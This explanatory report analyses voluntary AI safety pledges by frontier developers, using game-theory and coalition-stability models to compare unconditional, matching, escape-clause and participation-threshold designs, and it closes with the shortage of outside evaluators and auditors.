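# Conditional and Partial-Compliance Designs for Voluntary AI Safety Pledges

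## Voluntary safety pledges and the problem of partial compliance

A safety pledge is a public promise by an AI developer to take safety measures that no law requires of it. The measures can be cheap, such as publishing test results, or expensive, such as holding back a finished model until its safeguards work. Most pledges come from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A developer that pledges alone usually does so in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do about them. Developers also pledge together, mostly with a government as host, as they did at the White House in 2023 (White House, *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023*, 2023) and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. In September 2026 six companies signed another White House document, which *Trump,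 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Sixteen companies, from Amazon to Zhipu.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024; full text in the AGORA policy database). Four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable. If safeguards cannot keep the risk below those thresholds, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

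No court enforces a voluntary safety pledge. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a company can withdraw from one at any time and for any reason, and may face few immediate consequences. Wildeford also thinks a pledge carries some weight, because breaking it can damage a company's reputation and lead the government to intervene, and because a practice that many companies adopt can become the standard by which a court judges whether one of them was negligent.

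Because joining a safety pledge is optional, the usual result is partial compliance. Some developers never sign, and others sign but do less than they promised, or do it in a way that outsiders cannot check. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had not yet published a safety framework. A developer that keeps its word therefore has to decide how others' conduct should affect its own, and it can do this when it writes the pledge. It can promise a fixed set of measures, make the measures depend on what rivals do, or have the promise take effect only once enough rivals have joined.

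### Who pays and who benefits

A company that makes a safety pledge bears the burden of keeping it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists data collection, testing, research into social effects, and sometimes technical research to make a system reliably safe. Safer products are also more constrained. A self-driving car with a speed limit performs worse, and a company that refuses to build a certain kind of facial recognition gives up the revenue. The largest burden may be delay, since a developer that tests for longer can lose the advantages of arriving first. However, the paper notes that late entrants sometimes do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneer's research and the market's reaction, which makes delay less of a disadvantage in those cases.

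Developers get part of the benefit of their spending on safety, because customers pay more for a product they trust and companies with fewer accidents face fewer lawsuits. But much of the benefit goes to other people. For example, errors in software that predicts whether an accused person will reoffend hurt the accused, who did not buy the software. Companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

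If one developer's precautions make a catastrophe less likely, everyone benefits, including its competitors, and the developer cannot exclude any of them. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. It allows free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. A developer that skips safety tests still benefits from the slightly lower risk when a competitor runs them.

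In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the mismatch. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake, so a lab that speeds up bears only its share of the loss it may cause. With three equal labs, the other two bear two thirds of the industry's expected loss from one lab's extra speed. The labs do not consider losses outside the industry.

### Why joint safety is hard to hold

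Two developers, A and B, are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a developer loses 3 points by adopting a full set of safeguards, and the lower risk gives both developers 2 points, whichever one adopted the safeguards. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | B keeps safeguards | B drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: −1, B: 2 |
| **A drops safeguards** | A: 2, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

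If A and B both keep their safeguards, each gains 2 points from its own and 2 from the other's but loses 3 by maintaining its own, for a net gain of 1. If neither does, each gets 0, so both prefer joint safety to joint neglect. But A gets one more point by dropping its safeguards, whatever B does. If B keeps its safeguards, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. If B drops its safeguards, A gets −1 by keeping its own and 0 by dropping them. The same is true for B.

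The two developers end up at 0 and 0, the table's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a state in which no one gains by changing course alone. Joint safety is not an equilibrium because either developer could gain a point by abandoning it. Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. Axios applied the term to the AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading developers had signed a petition to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, an approach known as pacing.

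In this table, more trust would not help. If A thinks B will keep its safeguards with probability *p*, then keeping its own is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1), or 2*p* − 1, to A, while dropping them is worth 2*p*, which is always more. Now suppose customers and courts reduce a developer's payoff by 1.5 points if it drops its safeguards while its rival keeps them. Dropping is then worth only 0.5*p*, so keeping is worth more when *p* is above two thirds. It is now an equilibrium for both developers to keep their safeguards, but it is still one for both to drop them, and which they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

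Askell and colleagues, who set out the general form of this calculation, list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, a larger gain from joint safety, a smaller loss for a developer that shows restraint when its rivals don't, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse outcome when everyone is careless. They also warn against taking the two-by-two table too literally, because safety comes in degrees, real developers interact repeatedly, and one company often cannot tell whether another has kept an agreement. Repetition tends to make cooperation easier, since a developer that cheats can lose its rivals' future cooperation, but poor visibility makes it harder.

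A promise can also change the game, depending on its form. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma, but an unconditional one is not. In the first table, if A promises to keep its safeguards whatever happens, B gets 1 point for keeping its own and 2 for dropping them, so B drops them. If A promises to keep its safeguards only as long as B does, B gets 1 point for keeping its own and 0 for dropping them, so B keeps them. This works only if A can observe what B does and B believes that A would drop its safeguards in response, even though doing so would conflict with a safety-minded company's goals.

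### Four designs

There are more ways to write the condition when there are more than two developers. Suppose there are five of equal size and the numbers are the same as before, so each developer's safeguards take 3 points from it and give 2 points to each of the five, itself included. If all five adopt safeguards, each ends with 7. If four adopt them and the fifth, E, refuses, the four end with 5 each and E with 8. If none adopt them, all end with 0. The sample clauses below are invented in the style of real ones.

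| Design | Sample clause | What the other four owe after E refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional pledge | "We will keep these safeguards on every model we release." | The full safeguards |
| Matching pledge | "We will keep our safeguards at the average level of the other leading developers." | A level that falls with E's |
| Pledge with an escape clause | "We will keep these safeguards, but may lower them if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without equivalent ones." | The full safeguards, until E releases such a model |
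| Pledge with a participation threshold | "These safeguards bind us once four of the five leading developers have signed." | The full safeguards, because four have signed |

An unconditional pledge holds whatever rivals do, so the other four act the same way even though E refuses to join. The public keeps most of the protection. E is a point better off than if it had joined, and each of the other four can see that it would have gained in the same way by refusing.

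A matching pledge, a promise to meet the level of safety that others actually meet, can unravel because of a single holdout if it is based on the average. Suppose full safeguards count as 100 and E's count as 0. Each of the four signatories sees three other developers at 100 and one at 0, so it drops to 75. At the next review the average of the others is 56, then 42, and it keeps falling towards zero. A promise to match the weakest rival would bring all four to zero in one step, while a promise to match the median rival would leave them at 100, because E alone does not change the median. Even if all five sign, any common level, including zero, satisfies every pledge, so something other than the matching rule has to set the starting level.

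Under an escape clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without equivalent ones, E's refusal alone has no effect. If E is two years behind, the clause may never be triggered. If E is at the frontier, each of the four is permitted, but not required, to lower its safeguards, and the outcome depends on how each uses that discretion and on the clause's conditions. Under the clause in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Without that last condition, a clause would let all four lower their safeguards to E's level.

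A participation threshold is the number or share of developers that must join before a pledge binds anyone. If the threshold is four out of five, E can refuse and still get its 8 points. If it is five out of five, E's refusal releases everyone, and E gets 0 instead of the 7 it would get by joining. E then has a strong reason to join, provided it expects the others to stay unbound without it. If E refuses anyway, out of stubbornness or because its costs are higher than the table assumes, the pledge produces no safeguards. A high threshold protects willing developers from carrying the cost in a small group, but requiring all five to join also lets any one of them block the pledge.

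### Three questions that often run together

Disputes about these designs get tangled because people answer one question with the answer to another.

How much safety is needed depends on what the models can do and how much risk a society will tolerate. A rival's carelessness does not lower this requirement, and may raise it if the harm depends on the total risk from all developers. The Seoul thresholds are an attempt to set the requirement in advance.

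How much a developer can do for safety on its own depends directly on its rivals, because a company that delays a release for more tests can lose customers to one that does not. It also depends on whether the company has a long lead and plenty of cash or is struggling to keep up.

How much a developer owes when others do less is a moral question that neither engineering nor accounting can settle. One possible view is that its duty stays the same, because other developers' failings do not excuse its own. Another is that each developer owes only its fair share of a joint effort. A third ties the duty to results, so that a developer can drop a burdensome measure that no longer makes anyone safer, but may have to do extra where its own effort can make up for a rival's neglect.

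Suppose the danger requires safeguards at level 100 and a developer can pay for only 60 without falling behind. That does not make 60 safe or show that 60 is all the developer owes, since it could also decline to build the model. Companies sometimes present "We cannot afford it alone", which is an argument about cost, as an argument about risk. Some policies now separate the two. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. Pledge designs also differ in how they treat what a developer can afford and what it owes. An unconditional pledge at level 100 makes no allowance for what the developer can afford. An escape clause addresses what the developer owes, at least by specifying what it is permitted to do. A participation threshold leaves open what willing developers should do while they wait for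 the rest.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models show what follows from stated payoffs and which assumptions a result depends on. For example, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose a development speed at every moment, from a full stop to a full race, and assume that development has no direct cost. Their results may not hold for five firms with very large computing bills. A model also cannot establish that its payoffs are the real ones, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the same reservation about applying game models and experiments to actual AI development.

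In laboratory experiments, people play such games for real money. Experimenters can change one rule at a time, such as the threshold, and isolate its effect more easily than in any other setting. But the players decide only for themselves, over about an hour and for small sums, and don't answer to a board or investors.

Other industries and treaties involve large costs, determined rivals and decades of experience, which laboratory experiments lack. But nobody assigned their designs at random. Firms that join a strict code may already have been careful, and governments may sign treaties that require little of them. Chemicals and fishing also differ from AI in how fast the technology changes and how easily an inspector can see a violation.

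A developer's written policies are good evidence of what it has promised and where it has left itself discretion. Successive versions also show which promises it came to regret. But written policies are weak evidence of what the developer will do under pressure.

Compliance records are a more direct measure of what companies do, but an uneven one. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether its safeguards work or whether it would have released a model sooner without the pledge. Even a perfect record doesn't show that a pledge changed a company's behavior, because the company may have promised only what it already planned to do.

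The joint attempts to slow AI development in 2026 are the only kind of evidence that involves the relevant companies under the relevant pressures, but they are few and recent. Some of their deadlines have not yet passed. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies in the September accord have until 31 December to hire external auditors. The deadlines for their control standards and board reviews fall in January.

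## What public-goods models predict about how many developers join

Once enough rivals have signed a safety pledge, a developer can do better by staying out, as the holdout did in the example with five developers. But if every developer stays out, there is no pledge to free ride on. Economists predict how many will sign with a standard method they first developed for cartels.

### The test for a stable coalition

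A cartel is a group of firms that hold back output to raise the price, which also helps firms that never joined. d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues proved in *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983) that in their model an outsider always earns more than a member, because it sells at the cartel's price without cutting its own output. The economist George Stigler had noticed something similar about mergers, whose promoters could expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from each firm.

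Stigler argued that this would make cartels unstable. His argument leaves out the effect of a departure on the price. When a firm leaves a small cartel, the price can fall so far that the firm earns less outside than it did inside. d'Aspremont and colleagues therefore call a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, allowing for the effect of the firm's own move. They showed that a finite number of identical firms always has at least one stable cartel. Starting with one member and adding outsiders one at a time, for as long as the joiner gains, produces one. A stable cartel can be small. In their worked example, the only one has three members, however many more firms there are.

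Environmental economists began using the test in the 1990s, since clean air is a public good. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, cite Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) among the early applications. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) was another. In it, Barrett concluded that when many countries share a resource, treaties can do little to improve on what would happen without them.

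### Six firms and one pledge

In a simple example with six identical firms, each firm that adopts a set of safeguards gives every firm 2 points, including itself, and loses 5. With *k* adopters, each adopter ends with 2*k* − 5 points and each outsider with 2*k*. The example also assumes that members of the pledge choose together what is best for the group while outsiders choose alone, as *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) assumes for countries.

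A firm on its own never adopts, because it would give up 5 to gain 2. A group of two doesn't either, because each adoption brings the pair only 4. In a group of three, each adoption brings the members 6 in total, so they adopt.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (no one adopts) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 21 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 28 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
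| 6 | 7 | – | 42 |

A coalition of three members is stable. If one left, the other two would stop adopting and the leaver's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. If an outsider joined, its payoff would fall from 6 to 3. Larger coalitions are unstable because a member would gain by leaving. Its payoff would rise from 3 to 6 in a coalition of four, from 5 to 8 in a coalition of five, and from 7 to 10 in a coalition of six. So three firms adopt, and the industry's total payoff is half of what it would be under full adoption.

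Barrett shows that in games like this one, the stable number of signatories is the smallest whole number above the cost of adopting divided by the benefit each party gets from one adoption. Here the ratio is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, so three firms sign. The result doesn't depend on the size of the industry, so three would still sign if there were sixty firms with the same payoffs.

The rule has an awkward implication, which the following figures show for six firms and a cost of 5.

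| Benefit of each adoption to each firm | Stable number of members | Total gain with that number | Total gain if all six adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3 | 21 | 42 |
| 4 | 2 | 38 | 114 |

Everyone joins when there is almost nothing to gain. As safeguards become more valuable, fewer firms join and the industry misses out on more of the possible gain, although it still ends up better off than before. Cheaper safeguards can reduce the total gain. If the benefit is 2 and the cost falls from 5 to 3, the stable number of members falls from three to two and the total gain falls from 21 to 18. A member stays only because the pledge would collapse if it left, so anything that lets a smaller group continue without it removes its reason to stay.

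### When the pledge requires all six

Suppose the six firms add a participation threshold of six. As with the five developers, one refusal would release everyone from the pledge, so each firm signs to get 7 points instead of 0. In theory, the threshold doubles the industry's gain.

But if one firm refuses anyway, the other five can drop the pledge, as the clause provides, and get 0 each, or write a new one without the clause and get 5 each. The holdout can foresee that they would prefer the new pledge, so it expects 10 points from refusing, compared with 7 from joining. The threshold therefore works only if the holdout believes that the other five would give up 5 points each to punish it. Thresholds of five and four have the same weakness, since the remaining firms would earn 3 or 1 points each, respectively, by going ahead. A threshold of three is the only one above two that the firms would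 want to enforce, but three firms would have joined without it.

Barrett builds this objection into the theory by requiring that an agreement survive renegotiation. Firms that meet face to face can always agree to forgive a defector, so a punishment deters only if the punishers prefer it to forgiveness. This requirement also limits what repeated dealings can achieve. Suppose a firm that cheated must make amends by adopting alone for one period while the others suspend their safeguards. Whether the others carry out this punishment depends on the size of the group, however patient the firms are. In a group of six, each of the other five gets 2 points by punishing and 7 by forgiving, so they forgive. In a group of three, each of the other two gets 2 by punishing and 1 by forgiving, so they punish.

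The threat of a partial collapse may be enough to keep firms in a pledge. *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* models countries that predict the consequences of their membership decisions before they make them. In the six-firm example, a firm thinking of leaving might likewise expect others to follow one by one until the three that remain have a reason to stay. It would then have 6 points outside the pledge, compared with 7 if all six had stayed. If firms expect this, all six can stay in the pledge without a threshold. But the margin is only one point, and a firm that expects the other five to stay because they believe in the pledge will leave.

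This is a problem for a developer that cares about safety, because the more its rivals believe it would keep its safeguards regardless, the less a participation threshold does to bring them in. A contract could in principle bind the five companies to withhold their safeguards if the threshold were missed, and Barrett notes that firms, unlike countries, can take one another to court where the law allows them to cooperate. But it is hard to imagine the companies' staff or a regulator accepting a contract that forbade precautions the companies could afford and wanted to take.

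### Why negotiators still write in a minimum

Minimum-participation clauses are common in treaties, so they presumably serve a purpose. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than the clause requires, and suggests that the clause usually helps countries coordinate but does little to deter free riding. In the six-firm example, a threshold of three is useful because it keeps the first firm to sign from giving up 5 points to gain 2 while it waits for two others, even though it doesn't bring in a fourth firm.

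In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) ask why countries that want to free ride would accept a minimum-participation clause. In their model, countries first choose the threshold, then decide whether to sign, and then decide how much to do. They find that only some countries join, but that even those intending to stay out agree to the rule. In the six-firm example, an outsider gets 6 points if three firms adopt and 10 if five do, so a firm that plans to stay out does better by voting for a threshold of five than for a threshold of three. Support for a high threshold is therefore poor evidence that a developer means to join.

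Voting might go better if firms don't yet know whether they will be inside or outside the agreement. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) analyses a game in which players vote on the threshold before the agreement forms. If each of the six firms is equally likely to end up inside, it can expect 3.5 points from a threshold of three, about 5.8 from a threshold of five and 7 from a threshold of six. It would vote for six if it trusted everyone to honor the result. Drafters may not need to get the threshold exactly right. In *Creating a good atmosphere*, Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) found that the best ratification level for a treaty is fairly robust to changes in circumstances.

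### A model built for AI pledges

Firms in a stable-coalition model calculate. In LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, developers copy one another instead, and the model is about ethical norms for AI research in particular. Each member of a population either cooperates, by following the norm, or defects, by ignoring it. The model draws groups at random from this population, and each member starts with an endowment *b*. Five parameters determine what happens next:

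- *N*, the size of each group
- *c*, the share of the endowment that a cooperator pays
- *p\**, the critical share of cooperators that a group needs to avoid harm
- *r*, the perceived probability of harm if the group falls short
- *m*, the perceived share of the endowment that each member would then lose

The critical number of cooperators, *n\**, is *p\** × *N* rounded up. Let Θ equal 1 if the group reaches that number and 0 if it doesn't. A cooperator's payoff is

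π_C = *b*Θ + *b*(1 − *rm*)(1 − Θ) − *cb*

and a defector in a group with the same number of cooperators gets

π_D = π_C + *cb*.

Everyone keeps the full endowment if the group succeeds and loses a fraction *rm* of it, on average, if the group fails. Cooperators also pay *cb* in either case. The paper's main text counts a group that exactly reaches the critical number as a success, but a footnote counts it as a failure. The calculations here follow the main text. The cost *c* does not depend on how many others cooperate, so the model does not cover costs that rise with adoption.

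One developer in a group of five is deciding whether to cooperate. The group needs three cooperators, the endowment is 1, the cost is 0.1 and the expected loss *rm* is 0.5.

| Cooperators among the other four | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A developer gains from cooperating only if exactly two of the others cooperate, because its cooperation then brings the group to the threshold. Otherwise it gives up 0.1 without changing the outcome, since the group fails if fewer than two others cooperate and succeeds without it if more than two do.

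A developer doesn't know how many others will cooperate, so its decision depends on the chance that its own cooperation brings the group to its threshold. Cooperating is worthwhile on average when that chance is greater than *c* ÷ *rm*, which is 20% here. If each of the other four cooperates with probability *x*, the chance that exactly two do is 6*x*²(1 − *x*)², which exceeds 20% when *x* is between about 24% and 76%. Cooperation shrinks towards zero if it starts below that range, but within the range it grows until about three quarters of the population cooperates. It stops there because another cooperator would probably be surplus. At that level, about nine in ten groups succeed.

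### How copying changes the outcome

Developers in this model don't make that calculation. At each step the model picks one of them at random, and a second as its role model. If their payoffs are π_f and π_r, the developer copies the role model's choice with probability

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[λ(π_f − π_r)]).

The number λ sets how strongly payoffs drive copying. LaCroix and Mohseni set it to 5, so a developer copies a role model that earns 0.1 more about 62% of the time and one that earns 0.1 less about 38% of the time. They also include a mutation rate of 0.10 to represent error and experimentation. Mutations can carry a population past a barrier like the 24% in the example, in either direction.

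The simulations use a population of 100, an endowment of 1 and groups of 1 to 20. For each setting, they compute which way the population tends to move in the short run and how much time it spends in each state over the long run. The results fall into four patterns. In the first, everybody defects. In the second, which is rare, everybody cooperates. In the third and fourth, universal defection and a mixture of cooperators and defectors are both stable. The population spends most of its time near the mixture in the third pattern. In the fourth, it spends most of its time near universal defection, so the mixture can be stable and still almost never occur.

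Developers have less reason to cooperate in larger groups, a result that LaCroix and Mohseni call perhaps the most surprising. A developer in a group of one decides the outcome alone, but in a very large group its choice makes almost no difference, and defectors do better because they avoid the cost of cooperating. If half the group must cooperate, the chance that a developer's choice will decide the outcome is at most 37.5% in a group of five, 26% in a group of ten and 18% in a group of twenty. With the cost and expected loss used above, cooperating is worthwhile only if that chance is more than 20%, so it is never worthwhile in a group of twenty.

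Cooperation weakens overall as groups grow, but not with every increase in size, because the number of cooperators a group needs rounds up to a whole number. LaCroix and Mohseni also offer a proof that cooperation always weakens, which is too strong. Suppose 90% of the population cooperates and at least half of each group must cooperate for it to succeed. A developer's choice then has a 4.9% chance of deciding the outcome in a group of five, which needs three cooperators, but a 2.7% chance in a group of four, which needs two.

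In the model, lower costs and higher perceived risk both make cooperation more likely, but even a low cost doesn't guarantee it. Only the product of *r* and *m* matters, so a 10% chance of losing everything has the same effect as a certain loss of 10%. Because both numbers are perceptions, LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the risk may do less harm than understating it. That seems doubtful for a pledge that has to last, since developers that learn they joined because of exaggerated warnings may be harder to recruit the next time.

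They also find that cooperation generally does better when a group needs a smaller share of cooperators. For the group of five in the example, the picture is a little more complicated:

| Cooperators needed | Cooperating pays when the share of others who cooperate is |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | below 33% |
| 3 of 5 | between 24% and 76% |
| 5 of 5 | above 67% |

Cooperation can start from nothing when one cooperator is enough, but it stalls at about a third of the population. If the group needs all five members to cooperate, cooperation can't sustain itself until it reaches two thirds of the population, after which it keeps growing.

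These figures do not show where to set a pledge's participation threshold. In the model, the danger determines the critical number, and cooperators contribute even if too few others join them. Under a pledge with a participation threshold, developers contribute nothing until enough have signed. If the five developers use a clause that binds them only once three have signed, signing gives a higher expected payoff than staying out at any share of signers up to about 77%. The lower barrier disappears because a developer that signs too early loses nothing. The upper barrier hardly moves because a developer that expects three others to sign still gains 0.1 by staying out.

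### Where the two models disagree

Cheaper safeguards help in LaCroix and Mohseni's model but can reduce membership in the six-firm example. In that example, every adoption lowers the risk a little, so a cheaper safeguard makes adoption worthwhile for a smaller group even if the other firms stay out. LaCroix and Mohseni assume that nothing improves until the group reaches a critical number, which doesn't depend on the cost, so a group below that number gains nothing by continuing to adopt safeguards.

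Which of these is closer to AI probably depends on the danger. If each developer has its own small chance of causing an accident, every careful developer removes roughly its share of the risk, as in the six-firm example. Misuse can be different, because someone who wants help building a weapon can go to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, and five careful developers may achieve little if the sixth is careless. Economists call this a weakest-link public good. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* gives the example of an island that is only as safe from flooding as its lowest dyke. If the six firms each gained 12 points when all of them adopted and nothing otherwise, all six could adopt without any clause, since a firm that left would see its net gain fall from 7 points to 0. They would still need to be confident that nobody would refuse, because one firm's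 refusal could deny the benefit to all of them.

The models also give different reasons for preferring small groups. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend aiming agreements at individual labs or professional organizations, but in their model a group that fails harms only itself, which would not be true of an AI catastrophe. In the six-firm example, small groups help because they make leaving unprofitable. If the firms sign two separate pledges with three members each, all six adopt and each gets 7. If one firm then leaves, its two partners stop adopting, because each adoption would cost 5 and bring the pair only 4. The firm that left still gets 6 from the other pledge, one less than before. The two small pledges therefore hold, although a single pledge of six would break, and neither relies on a threat that the firms would not want to carry out.

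Using two pledges instead of one depends on groups of exactly the right size, and it helps less when there are many firms. With sixty firms, two pledges with three members each would cover only a tenth of them. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* likewise reports that Barrett's pessimistic result still holds for a large number of players when there are two agreements instead of one. Frontier AI has few enough developers for the idea to be worth considering.

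### If firms differ, compromise or cheat

Finus (2004) points out in *Modesty pays* that the standard model helps explain why cooperation is difficult but can't account for treaties that nearly every country has joined, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The reason may lie in the model's assumptions.

Real developers differ from one another. Suppose one of the six firms has more to lose from a catastrophe, so that each adoption is worth 6 points to it and 2 to each of the others. It adopts on its own, since it gains 6 points and gives up 5. It also gains 6 whenever another firm adopts, while that firm has a net loss of 3. If it transfers 4 points to each of the others in return for adopting, all of them accept and everyone is better off. The transfer might take the form of free safety tools or shared research. However, *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries*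 finds that the number of signatories doesn't depend on certain kinds of difference between countries.

A developer may also want to restrain itself. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, find that more countries sign when governments want to constrain their successors, especially if politics is unstable. By analogy, a chief executive who fears what a future board might do under pressure from investors has a reason to sign that the six-firm payoffs leave out.

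Safety is also a matter of degree. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reviews a series of models of the AI race and acknowledges that these models consider only the extremes of safe and unsafe development. This simplification can exclude a good compromise. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) shows that a coalition can be large, and can grow over time, if its members cooperate only partly.

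A modest pledge can produce more safety than an ambitious one, as a variation on the six-firm example shows. Each firm can choose any level of effort. Every firm gains 2 points for each unit of effort by any of the six, and loses five times the square of its own effort, so each added precaution takes away more points than the last. A firm acting alone chooses 0.2. If members do what is best for the whole group, at most three firms join. They choose 0.6 each while the others stay at 0.2, for a total of 2.4. If members instead give only 30% weight to one another's benefit, all six join and choose 0.5 each, for a total of 3.0. A firm that left would drop from 4.75 points to 4.6, because the remaining five would reduce their effort to 0.44 each. The total of 3.0 is still much less than the 7.2 that would be best for the six together.

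The assumption that signatories keep their word is the hardest to accept. LaCroix and Mohseni make it in a footnote, and McEvoy and colleagues note that most work on stable coalitions relies on it too. In the pledge of three, a member that secretly dropped its safeguards would save 5 points and lose 2. Barrett argues that a treaty that deters countries from leaving will also deter them from cheating, because a cheat can do no more damage than a country that has left. But that argument requires everyone to see what everyone else does, and a developer's rivals can't easily see how thoroughly it tests its models.

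If members can hide their conduct, they need an inspector, and McEvoy and colleagues work out what happens when the members pay for one. The expected penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from cheating, which is 3 points in the six-firm example, so an inspector who catches half the cheats must fine each one caught at least 6 points. The inspector's fee also changes how many firms must join. At 2 points per member, a group of three would lose money, so the stable number rises to four. Above 7 points per member, a group of any size would lose money. When McEvoy and colleagues tested such a scheme with students in a laboratory, 31.6% of members cheated, although the expected penalty exceeded the gain.

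*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which developers can make a binding safety commitment and accept a sanction if they break it. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, this arrangement produces high levels of whichever behavior is best for the group, at every level of risk the model covers. The result depends on the sanction, which most AI safety pledges lack.

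## What happens when each adopter's costs rise with the number of adopters

In both the six-firm example and LaCroix and Mohseni's model, the cost of adopting stays the same however many others adopt. That is doubtful for AI developers, who compete for the specialists and customers they need to keep a safety pledge. If adopting costs the sixth adopter much more than the first, adoption can stop early, and a promise to follow others gets harder to keep as more developers join.

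### Why costs could move either way

Many pledges call for outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, or for auditors, who check whether a company does what it says. When several developers want the same few specialists, they pay higher fees, wait longer or get less thorough work. Developers also need their own safety staff, and may hire them away from the evaluators.

The effect on lost business is harder to predict. Suppose a tenth of every firm's customers would leave for a model with fewer restrictions. If one of six equal firms adopts safeguards, it loses a tenth of its sales, and the other five share the gain. If five adopt, each still loses a tenth at first, but the sixth gains all of those sales and grows by half. It can spend the extra revenue on a better model, which may then attract customers who don't mind the restrictions. Each adopter's loss could therefore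 grow until the last firm adopts, and then largely disappear because no less restricted model is left. But if the sixth firm lacks the computing capacity to serve so many new customers, each adopter's loss may instead shrink as more firms adopt, because fewer rivals are left to take its customers.

The effect of wider adoption on reputation is similarly ambiguous. The first developer to adopt can present itself to customers and recruits as the careful one, but the sixth cannot. This smaller benefit reduces a firm's net gain from adopting, just as a higher cost would. But staying out becomes more conspicuous as adoption spreads, so the gap between members' and outsiders' reputations may not narrow at all.

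Some costs should fall as more developers join. Developers can share tests and tools, and common standards mean they don't have to work out the terms of each evaluation from scratch. METR has contributed to two such standards, STREAM and AEF-1. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint body to test advanced models before release. If more companies joined that body, more would share its overheads. The International Accord, a safety agreement for garment factories, already sets each brand's fee partly by the number of signatories (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*).

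### How many evaluators there are

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. It put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's, who test models mainly for deception, at 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but a company is unlikely to hire a government body as its auditor.

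*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers draw on the same few outside evaluators. It traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and 68% were internal.

More money does not quickly produce more evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the funds it needed but could not find enough people, even at salaries of up to $503,000 (金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, 2026). METR then had 35 staff. In October it emerged that six of its people would get employee-style access to developers' work (Irwin, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, 2026). If that took all their time, it would occupy about a sixth of METR's staff.

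The White House Accord adds to the demand for evaluators. Stan reported that the six companies each agreed to hire outside auditors and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. The two searches overlap because, as Kalkar and colleagues note, the pool of qualified evaluators is small and consists largely of developers' staff and the evaluators they already contract. The net increase is unclear, since OpenAI and Anthropic already had standing relationships with outside evaluators. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits, which lets auditors spread out the work but weakens the promise.

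Legislation will add more audits and evaluations. An Illinois law requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months. A Massachusetts bill that Irwin describes would require a compliance audit every year and risk evaluations of models roughly every four months, which for six companies means at least 18 evaluations and six audits a year.

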